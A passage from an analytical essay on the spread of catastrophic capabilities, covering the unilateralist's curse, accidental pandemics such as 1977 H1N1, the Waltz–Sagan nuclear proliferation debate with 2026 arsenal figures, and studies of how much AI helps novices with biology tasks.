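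### Do the wish and the skill ever meet?

The usual explanation for the lack of catastrophic attacks is that few people have both the desire and the ability to kill on a huge scale. Gaining that ability takes years of study, steady work and the trust of colleagues, which probably excludes most of the people who would like to end the world.

In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, someone with the skill to carry out a biological attack was also willing to kill, though he apparently did not want to kill millions.

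Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this protection matters. Suppose one person in a million would use a catastrophic weapon and one in 10,000 has the skill to make it. If skill and motive were unrelated, a world of 8 billion people would contain 0.8 people with both, on average. If people willing to use the weapon are ten times less likely than others to acquire the skill, the figure falls to 0.08. Now suppose better tools give the skill to one person in 100 and remove the need for long training, so that willing people are as likely as anyone else to have it. There would then be 80 people with both, a thousand times as many as before, although the number of skilled people would have risen only a hundredfold.

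In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says that most individual attackers are disturbed and unskilled, and that they might gain the most from AI that made killing easier. He thinks it unlikely that attacks would start the moment they became widely possible, but he worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people over several years.

The argument is sound if the tools replace the skill. Aum could read the scientific literature but still failed because it lacked laboratory experience, so a tool that only explained things better would not have solved its main problem. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the chance of terrorists destroying civilisation is very low at present, because those with such ambitions have always fallen far short of the ability to achieve them, but that advances such as AI could lower the barriers considerably.

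They also point out that someone could do enormous harm without any catastrophic capability. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a saboteur inside the space agency could doom everyone by delaying the mission to deflect it. Such sabotage takes modest skill, but it works only if another disaster is already coming.

Not everyone thinks people with apocalyptic motives deserve most of the attention. In the 2023 chapter, Torres discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened, and the answer could easily be someone who never wanted a catastrophe.

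### The unilateralist's curse

People who all want the best for humanity can still do something terrible if any one of them can do it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

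The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of an act to the world, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error, and acts if the total comes out above zero. If V is negative, an agent therefore acts wrongly whenever their error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is smaller than x. Then:

chance that one agent acts wrongly: p = 1 − F(−V)

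chance that at least one of N agents does: 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single agent goes wrong only if their error is more than one standard deviation too optimistic, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With more agents, the chance that somebody goes wrong climbs quickly. It climbs much more slowly if the act is so bad that only a wild misjudgement could make it look good, as when V is −3:

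| Number of agents | Chance that somebody acts if V is −1 | Chance that somebody acts if V is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | 74% |

The risk that a well-meaning agent will commit an obviously terrible act is thus fairly low with a handful of agents, but not with a thousand. The figures for V = −3 depend heavily on the assumption that misjudgements follow a bell curve, because they come from the curve's far edge. If people make wild misjudgements more often than a bell curve implies, the danger arises with far fewer agents.

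The formula is the same as in Sotos's model, except that p is the chance of a mistake instead of the annual chance of an attack. None of the agents is reckless or biased, and on average they judge the act correctly, but the most optimistic agent decides what happens.

Adding agents helps when the act is good. If V is +1, a single agent wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, while five agents almost never all hold back. The curse also works in reverse where any one agent can block something, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, because the most pessimistic agent then decides.

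This happens only if the agents' errors are at least partly independent. If all five agents relied on the same report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful act would be 16 per cent, the same as for one agent. The model also leaves out agents who act because they fear a rival will act first.

Real cases are messier because people rarely agree afterwards on the action's value, V. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told fellow scientists, which Bostrom and colleagues say set off the British atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake in 1859 when he released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few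 "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits there but had not.

### What a well-meaning agent should do about it

One remedy is for the agents to talk to each other, since they may agree once they pool their information. But sometimes they will still disagree, and sometimes they can't talk. They may not know who the others are, and if they are deciding whether to reveal a dangerous discovery, explaining it to the others already gives it away. Szilard faces this problem in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

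An agent who can't consult anyone can still be more cautious. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winner has probably overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. In the same way, an agent should ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best level of caution when the true values of possible acts also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

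In the example where V is −1, that higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four agents acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The threshold rarely prevents a good act. If V is +1, at least one agent still acts 94 per cent of the time.

The remaining option is to accept someone else's decision, even if one privately disagrees. Almost any decision rule will do. If only the tallest agent may act, for example, the chance of a wrongful act falls back to 16 per cent however many agents there are. A majority vote is better still, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With five agents and V at −1, a majority votes for the act only about 3 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree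 on guidelines.

These rules work only for people who follow them. For example, four countries may agree to vote on whether to cool the planet with aerosols, while a fifth takes part in the vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Obeying national law doesn't solve this either, because the country that most favours the idea is the most likely to allow it. It is also unclear who should vote. The people able to act may be a biased sample, because those who thought the idea was bad may never have learnt how to carry it out.

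### Is it really a curse?

One objection is that rational agents would correct for the problem without any rule, by applying the auction reasoning fully. Each agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have presumably all judged the act harmful, so even an agent who likes it should hold back. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone holds back whatever they think, and the others' inaction is no longer evidence that they judged the act harmful. Game theorists met the same puzzle in juries that must be unanimous. The solution is for agents who think the act is good to go ahead only some of the time, at random.

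Suppose fifteen scientists must each decide whether to publish a finding. The finding is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, each scientist's private impression of it is right 75 per cent of the time, and publishing a harmful finding is as bad as withholding a good one. If each scientist follows their own impression, a harmful finding is published 99 per cent of the time. If all are perfectly rational, each one who likes the finding publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent, and a harmful finding is published 43 per cent of the time. In this example, adding more scientists hardly changes that figure. If they decided by majority vote, a harmful finding would be published less than 2 per cent of the time.

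So rationality alone removes over half of the risk and keeps it from approaching certainty, but it is still a poor substitute for a vote. It also requires each scientist to know roughly how many others are in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a version of this solution but doubt that many people could manage it in practice.

Another objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov. It argues that people are already under plenty of pressure to conform, since dissenters risk prison, lawsuits and their careers, and that a general rule against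 acting alone would therefore mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, this may be because it offset people's tendency to defer too much. I think it matters more that the examples differ from the dangerous cases.

Tubman and Schindler risked their own safety to save particular people. Other doctors could test Semmelweis's advice to wash their hands and drop it if it failed. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. His case supports giving one person the power to stop a catastrophe, which is very different from the power to start something that nobody can undo.

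Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society already copes with much of the problem. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new molecule does little harm, because later trials exist to find its side effects. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. The curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies, where no such checks exist. Armstrong's example is research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous to study them. Its defenders judged it as they would ordinary research, relying on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and the general value of knowledge. Catastrophic capabilities usually fall into at least one of his categories, so his reply narrows the curse's scope, but the curse still applies to most of the cases that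 matter here.

### Accidents

Torres points out that far more people could cause a disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose, since everyone who handles something dangerous can make a mistake. Limiting access to trustworthy people helps less against accidents than against malice, because small risks still add up across thousands of well-run laboratories.

Malicious groups have accidents too. Several members of Aum accidentally inhaled the material they were producing. The material was harmless, but if it had been contagious and deadly, the cult might have started an epidemic before deciding to.

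The 1977 influenza outbreak is probably the best-known case of a pandemic that human error may have started. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from humans in 1957. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, then in the Soviet Union, and soon all over the world. It mainly infected people under about 20 or 25, who had been born too late to have much immunity. Most cases were mild, though estimates of deaths vary widely.

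The virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass from person to person, so this is very hard to explain unless the virus had spent most of the years since in a freezer. Many samples were also unusually sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats as a sign of work on live vaccines (those containing a weakened virus).

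Researchers differ on how firmly to state the conclusion. *Epidemiological indicators* states as fact that the virus was accidentally released from a laboratory. The article on frozen sequences says the most likely origin is a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial, and *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* says the virus "likely" returned through human negligence. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* calls the theories unconfirmed. The genetic evidence makes it almost certain that the virus came from storage, but how it got out, and from where, is unknown.

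If the 1977 H1N1 virus came from a vaccine trial, the cause was closer to misjudgement than to accident, because somebody chose to give people a live virus in the belief that this would protect them. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in April 1976, experts had urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain, after hearing that several investigators planned to develop and test them. This shows that some researchers were ready to take a risk that others thought unwise, but it doesn't show that a trial released the 1977 virus.

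An accident can also increase the number of actors who hold a dangerous pathogen. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2, a type of influenza that had stopped circulating in 1968, because someone had mistakenly included it in kits for testing how well laboratories identify viruses. Many of the laboratories presumably did not know they had it until the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told them to destroy it.

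## Did the spread of nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous?

Nuclear weapons provide the only long record of a catastrophic capability spreading. Between 1945 and 2006 the number of states that had them grew from one to nine, yet nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For more than forty years scholars have disagreed about whether the weapons make governments careful or the world has been lucky.

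### From one state to nine

The warhead numbers below are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026). They include retired warheads that still await dismantling.

| State | First nuclear test | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
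| Israel | none acknowledged | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |

The United States and Russia own 86 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. A war between them could well be a global catastrophe by Bostrom's measure, but it is less clear that any of the other seven nuclear states could cause one alone. The number of states that could cause such a catastrophe may therefore be much lower than nine.

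Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than people feared. Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there were about seven, counting Israel. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz also counted seven and thought there would someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen". He cited an estimate that more than forty countries could already make a bomb. In the 45 years since Waltz wrote, the total has risen by two.

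Some states abandoned nuclear weapons or plans to build them. South Africa built a few bombs, then disabled them in 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory, though Moscow had probably kept control of them. Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all dropped programmes or serious plans. Their reasons included cost, American pressure, American protection, changes of government and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, mentions that a government may also decide against nuclear weapons to avoid making its country a nuclear target.

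Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. This is encouraging, but their restraint took decades of bargaining with a fairly small number of governments.

### Waltz's case for slow spread

Governments go to war when they expect to win with few losses, or at least to survive losing, and they often guess wrong. Britain and France entered the Crimean War in the 1850s with vague plans and hopes of an easy victory. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were much more careful over Cuba in 1962, when a mistake could have destroyed both countries' cities. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons explain the difference. Before a conventional war, a government has to judge armies, alliances and morale, but anyone can see what a few nuclear warheads would do to a capital.

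This argument requires only that rulers be unwilling to risk losing everything, not that they be wise. Waltz points out that even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the usual examples of leaders too irrational to trust with a bomb, became cautious when foreign action might have threatened their hold on power. He expects weak nuclear states to be more careful than strong ones. Weak states' threats would also be easier to believe, because they would be defending their own survival, whereas a superpower has to convince people that it would risk its own cities for an ally.

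Kenneth Waltz concludes that "the measured spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared". By "measured" he means gradual, which he thinks is better than no spread at all. He also thinks gradual spread is better than rapid spread, because governments need time to learn what the weapons prevent them from doing.

Waltz accepts that a small nuclear state might one day use its weapons, but says that "the world will not end" if it does. He wrote this before climate scientists had modelled how smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin distant harvests. A regional nuclear war might therefore do much more harm to the rest of the world than he supposed.

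### What a second strike requires

Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim of an attack being able to hit back. A first strike is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike and reach the attacker to do unacceptable damage. States try to achieve this by hiding their weapons, moving them around, protecting them with concrete or putting them on submarines.

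If two rivals can both retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains much by striking first, and neither has to launch at once when radar shows something strange. If one of them can't retaliate, both may have reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario.

Waltz thinks a second-strike capability is easy to get. A small state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies believe there were more. An attacker would have to find every real one. In 1962 American air commanders promised they could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee 100 per cent.

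If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten hidden warheads, its chance of destroying all ten is only 35 per cent. With twenty warheads, that chance falls to 12 per cent. Few governments would attack at those odds, because a single surviving warhead could destroy a city.

This calculation assumes that the attacker must find each warhead separately. If one leak reveals all the hiding places, the chance of destroying every warhead could be close to 90 per cent, however many there are.

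### Why Sagan expects deterrence to fail

The best-known reply to Waltz is by the political scientist Scott Sagan (2003), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book he wrote with Waltz. Sagan agrees that no sensible state wants a nuclear war. But armed forces build, guard and would fire the weapons, and like other large organisations they follow fixed routines, protect their budgets and seldom learn until something has gone wrong. He thinks many new nuclear states will also lack civilian leaders strong enough to correct the military.

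Deterrence between two rivals can work only if the first to get the bomb does not attack while the other is still building its own. Waltz thought such an attack unlikely because the victim could start again. In his view, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981 only made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons.

Sagan found that senior American officers argued for preventive war for years. In 1950 President Truman dismissed the head of the Air War College for recommending it to the press. In 1953 General Nathan Twining warned that the United States would soon depend for its survival on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". President Eisenhower rejected preventive war partly because he could not see what to do with a ruined continent after winning. In the early 1960s American officials asked Moscow to help with, or at least tolerate, a strike on China's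 nuclear sites. In 1969 the Soviet armed forces prepared for such a strike.

None of these attacks happened, which supports Waltz, who also thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians. But the leaders who refused were civilians, and Sagan doubts that civilians will always be in charge. When he wrote, Pakistan's army had governed the country for more than half its history.

Armed forces have also been slow to protect their weapons. US Navy leaders did not want missile submarines, now the part of the American arsenal safest from attack, because they feared losing money for traditional ships. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no reliable ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike until the early 1980s.

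Even submarines can lose their protection through carelessness. In the early 1970s an American crew found a Soviet naval communications cable because the Soviets had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The US Navy tapped the cable, which carried unencrypted messages about submarine patrols, and could then keep an attack submarine behind every Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific. Having a large number of warheads is less reassuring when a single failure like this can expose many of them at once.

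Still, nobody attacked China while its weapons were vulnerable. A weak arsenal may deter an enemy who isn't sure how weak it is, as Waltz would expect. The danger is greatest when an enemy learns about the weakness and the owner doesn't know.

### Accidents, unauthorised launches and theft

The Cuban missile crisis is usually the main example of nuclear caution. Sagan shows that while the leaders were being careful, their forces were doing dangerous things they knew nothing about:

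- The US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a test flight that it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody seems to have considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence.
- Officers in Montana altered their missiles so that they could launch them without orders. Somebody later changed the evidence so that senior commanders would not find out.
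- The North American air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape, and the command learned of the mistake only after the expected explosion failed to occur.

Extra safeguards can create new risks. The United States built a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles, and kept a bomber circling above it to check whether a loss of contact meant an attack. The bombers on this mission carried thermonuclear weapons, and in January 1968 one crashed near Thule with four of them on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet strike.

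Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more trouble because they tend to have less money, less reliable warning systems and enemies just across the border. United Nations inspectors concluded that Iraq's unfinished bomb design was so unstable that a rifle bullet might have set it off. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. During the war, an ammunition bunker exploded with such force that both the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi officer authorised to fire might have mistaken the blast for a nuclear strike.

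Coups and civil wars add the danger that a weapon will be stolen. In 1961, France rushed a nuclear test in Algeria to keep rebellious soldiers from getting hold of the weapon. Every new arsenal is another possible source for actors who could never make a weapon themselves, and a thief might be much harder to deter than the government that built the bomb.

### Arming only some states

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker wanted nuclear weapons to spread selectively, to non-nuclear states that face a nuclear-armed enemy. In a sentence Sagan quotes, they argue that the chance of a conflict between two states becoming nuclear "decreases to zero when all nations are nuclear armed". The only nuclear attack in history fits their reasoning, since Japan could not retaliate against the United States.

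Spreading nuclear weapons from nine states to all of them could increase the danger before reducing it. If the danger comes from pairs of states in which only one has the bomb, the number of such pairs matters. With nine nuclear powers among the 193 members of the United Nations, there are 1,656. With twenty, there would be 3,460, and the number would not start to fall until about half the world's states had nuclear weapons. Most of these pairs have no quarrel, so it makes sense to choose carefully which states to arm. But a state that gets the bomb to deter one enemy can also use it to threaten its non-nuclear neighbours. Even if every state were armed, the danger would fall to zero only if no state ever fired at a nuclear-armed rival by mistake.

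John Mearsheimer, another supporter of selective spread, thought the world would be safer if Ukraine were a nuclear power. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 have strengthened his argument about Ukraine's security, but the rest of the world might not have been safer, since the same conflict could then have involved two nuclear states.

### Do nuclear rivals fight less?

Nuclear states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers count smaller conflicts instead. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) tests the stability–instability paradox. If two rivals both have secure second-strike forces, each may believe the other won't dare to start a nuclear war and therefore feel freer to fight a conventional one.

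The study covers every pair of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992 and counts each pair in each year as one observation. It includes 624 observations and 46 disputes, which can be threats or shows of force as well as fighting. Kroenig and Trager call a pair stable if each side could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland by missile, bomber or submarine. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 per cent of their observations and unstable pairs in 4 per cent. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if stability made no difference.

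After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, the estimated effect of stability is a 952 per cent increase in the probability of a dispute, from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year for an otherwise average pair. The size of this effect is very uncertain, since the 95 per cent ranges run from practically zero to 0.4 per cent for unstable pairs and from practically zero to 3.4 per cent for stable ones. The direction is better supported, and it stayed the same in analyses that left out the main nuclear rivals (the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan).

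Their measure of stability is also crude, because a missile that can reach the enemy's capital might still not survive a first strike. Rivals that expect trouble may also build better forces in response, although the effect remained when Kroenig and Trager checked for this.

Stable pairs could have more disputes and still face less risk of nuclear war. If they have two and a half times as many disputes, as the simple comparison suggests, stability must cut the chance of each dispute turning nuclear by more than 60 per cent to lower the total risk. With the 952 per cent estimate, the cut must be more than 90 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, because no dispute has turned nuclear. Kroenig and Trager still recommend secure nuclear forces, along with stronger conventional forces for smaller conflicts.

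Leaders of new nuclear states have tended to be aggressive at first and seem to become more restrained with experience. Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin in 1958 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962, but no later Soviet leader tried anything as risky against the United States. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought India at Kargil, in Kashmir, the next year, though scholars disagree about whether the tests encouraged the fighting.

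If new nuclear states are especially dangerous at first, Waltz was too optimistic about them but right to prefer that the weapons spread slowly. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, seven new nuclear states spread over 35 years would mean about two inexperienced ones at any time. Twenty within one decade would mean up to twenty at once, many of them facing rivals as inexperienced as themselves. But there have been so few new nuclear states that one or two unusual leaders could account for much of the pattern.

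### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

States have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 530 years, counting Israel from 1967, India from 1974 and South Africa from 1979 to 1990. The only nuclear attacks in that time were the two in August 1945.

By Sotos's formula, if each state had a one in 177 chance per year of starting a nuclear war, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 530 state-years without one, so the true risk is probably lower. But with nine states, a risk of one in 177 each would add up to about 5 per cent a year, and the median time to a nuclear war would be 14 years. The record is compatible with any total risk from almost zero to about 5 per cent a year.

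The record does little to separate the possibilities in between. If the risk is one in 1,000 per state per year, the chance of a record this good is 59 per cent. If it is one in 100,000, the chance is over 99 per cent. Someone who first thought these two risk levels equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only about 63 per cent.

The record also cannot show whether nine nuclear states are more dangerous than two. There has been no nuclear war with either number, so there are no rates to compare. The states that have the bomb are not a random sample. Each had the money, skill and political will to finish a long project, and outsiders worked hard to stop some of the governments they feared most. The forty-odd states that could have built a bomb by 1981 might have behaved differently with the bomb than the few that built one.

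Near misses provide some evidence, but optimists can point out that somebody always noticed the error, while pessimists can reply that somebody might not have. Nobody knows how likely any of these incidents was to end in nuclear war, but if each of ten serious incidents had even a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would was about 40 per cent.

It is also unclear why a more recent crisis did not turn nuclear. In autumn 2022, as Russian troops retreated in Ukraine, the CIA reportedly put the chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if the rout continued, according to *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026). American officials warned Moscow of severe consequences, and Russia gave up the city of Kherson that November without using nuclear weapons. The warnings may have worked, the CIA's estimate may have been too high, or the estimate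 may have been right and the outcome lucky.

Knopf thinks the historical record alone is unlikely to settle the argument unless there are several nuclear wars. He also points out that the theory that predicts better may not be the better guide to policy. Suppose deterrence works, as Waltz predicts, for nineteen pairs of rivals out of twenty. His theory would be very accurate, but a government that followed it might still regret doing so, because the twentieth pair could fight a nuclear war.

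### The nuclear situation in 2026

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The total fell only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads, while the number available for use rose from 9,614 to 9,745. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

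The number of nuclear states has not changed for twenty years, but the risk from each of them may be changing. New START, a 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and both countries are likely to deploy more warheads in the coming years. China has about 620 warheads, and by 2030 it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either the United States or Russia. France is also increasing its arsenal and no longer says how large it is.

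SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) finds that several nuclear states are lowering their threshold for using the weapons, and that submarine-based weapons are spreading, especially among China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Submarines should make a successful first strike harder, as Waltz would want. But a submarine on patrol needs complete weapons on board, far from the capital. For safety, Sagan recommended nearly the opposite, with small arsenals, civilian control of warheads, and bomb components stored away from the missiles.

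In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI reports that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz's theory explains the restraint better than it explains the attack, while the stability–instability paradox fits both. However, a strike on such a base could easily look like the start of an attempt to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces.

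The United States and Israel have also gone to war with Iran (Park, *South Korea moves to join Iran War under US pressure*, 2026). President Trump has ruled out using nuclear weapons there (Carnegie Endowment, *Proliferation News 9/1/26*, 2026). Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. They could conclude that a state suspected of wanting the bomb may be attacked before it gets one. Or they could conclude that having the bomb deters attack, since Iran had none and was attacked, while North Korea has about 60 and was not. A government that believes the second lesson has a reason to build quickly and in secret, which Waltz and Sagan would both dislike.

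Some of America's allies are discussing nuclear weapons more openly. Muzaffar (2026) reports in *Japan says it’s time for ‘taboo-free’ discussions about acquiring nuclear weapons* that Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, wants a debate on nuclear policy "without taboos", though he said the government was not committing itself to any policy. Since 1967 Japan's principles have ruled out possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. Those principles were still under debate when Japanese and South Korean lawmakers met in Seoul on 16 November, according to Asagiri (2026) in *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*. The Carnegie Endowment newsletter also reported a survey in which most South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons, amid doubts about American protection.

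Doubts about American protection have long been a reason to want a bomb. Britain and France kept or built nuclear forces partly because they were not sure that the United States would risk its own cities for them. In 1981 Waltz wrote that many South Korean officials thought a bomb would lose them more in American support than it was worth. South Korea has less to lose by building one if it comes to expect less American support anyway.

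A survey described in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) suggests that if either country acquired nuclear weapons, public support for doing the same could rise quickly in the other. One country's decision might therefore add two nuclear states. However, public support may not lead to a weapons programme, and Kennedy's mistaken forecast is a reason not to assume that states will build whatever weapons they can.

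European allies have mostly looked to France instead. Finland has joined a French nuclear deterrence initiative, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 15, 2026* (2026). This arrangement need not add another nuclear actor if France alone decides whether to fire. It could even reduce demand for new arsenals if the allies believe France's promise to protect them.

### Would deterrence work on other actors?

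Waltz assumes that an attacker governs a country that could be destroyed in retaliation, and that the victim can find out who attacked. He thinks an anonymous nuclear attack is unlikely because no government could be sure of hiding its role. Someone who releases a pathogen might have a much better chance of staying unidentified. Investigators took years to settle on a suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters, and nobody has established where the 1977 influenza virus came from.

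A few actors would not care if the victim identified them. Waltz observes that "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule", but the man who bombed the Palm Springs clinic had no such aim and expected to die. A second-strike capability is useless against someone like him, and it might also be useless against a small group hidden among innocent people in a city.

Firms and laboratories are easier to find and have plenty to lose, so the threat of fines, lawsuits and prison can influence them. But such threats do much less to prevent accidents. Sagan's warnings about routines, hidden mistakes and poor learning apply to almost any organisation that handles something dangerous, so his argument applies to other technologies much better than Waltz's.

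The pace of spread matters too. Nuclear weapons spread over decades, which gave a few states time to frighten each other and become more careful. All the nuclear states together have accumulated 530 actor-years of experience since 1945. If 10,000 people had a catastrophic capability, they would accumulate the same amount in about nineteen days.

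## Is catastrophic power spreading today?

Nuclear weapons spread slowly largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make. Biology has no single obstacle like that. AI has one, because building the best models takes enormous computing power, but using a finished model takes far less. Knowledge and tools are spreading quickly in both biology and AI, but it is much less clear whether the full means to kill a billion people are spreading too.

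### How many people could make a dangerous virus?

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. His estimate is far lower than the 180,000 authors Sotos found in PubMed because it covers only people with the skills to assemble a virus.

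Esvelt's forecast also depends on what other scientists publish. Virologists can rebuild many viruses from their genetic sequences, but few of those viruses are known to be able to start a pandemic. He worried that well-meaning researchers would identify ones that could and publish their findings. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic laboratory can make the information public even if every other laboratory would withhold it.

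Suppose the number reached 30,000 and each person had a one in a million chance per year of releasing such a virus. The total risk would be 3 per cent a year, with a median wait of 23 years. That would be very dangerous, but most pandemics fall far short of a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, and Bostrom's threshold is about 80 times that. To reach it, one of Esvelt's 30,000 would need a virus that spread about as well as Covid and killed far more of the people it infected. Nobody has publicly shown that a lone expert could make one.

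Esvelt's estimate covers people who already have the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. If AI could supply that skill, the number of capable people might grow from tens of thousands to millions.

### Does AI help beginners?

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted tasks that together resemble the work of rebuilding a virus. One group could use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the other could use only the internet.

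Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

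So the trial rules out a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible. Modest help can also compound over a long project. If each of five steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold, though the trial's completion rates show no sign of this.

The nine people who finished were beginners, and more than half of them worked without AI. They had a working laboratory and a clear set of tasks, which a secretive group would have to arrange for itself. Even so, basic laboratory skill may be easier to pick up than Aum's failures suggest.

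AI makes a much bigger difference to biology work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on this kind of work. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

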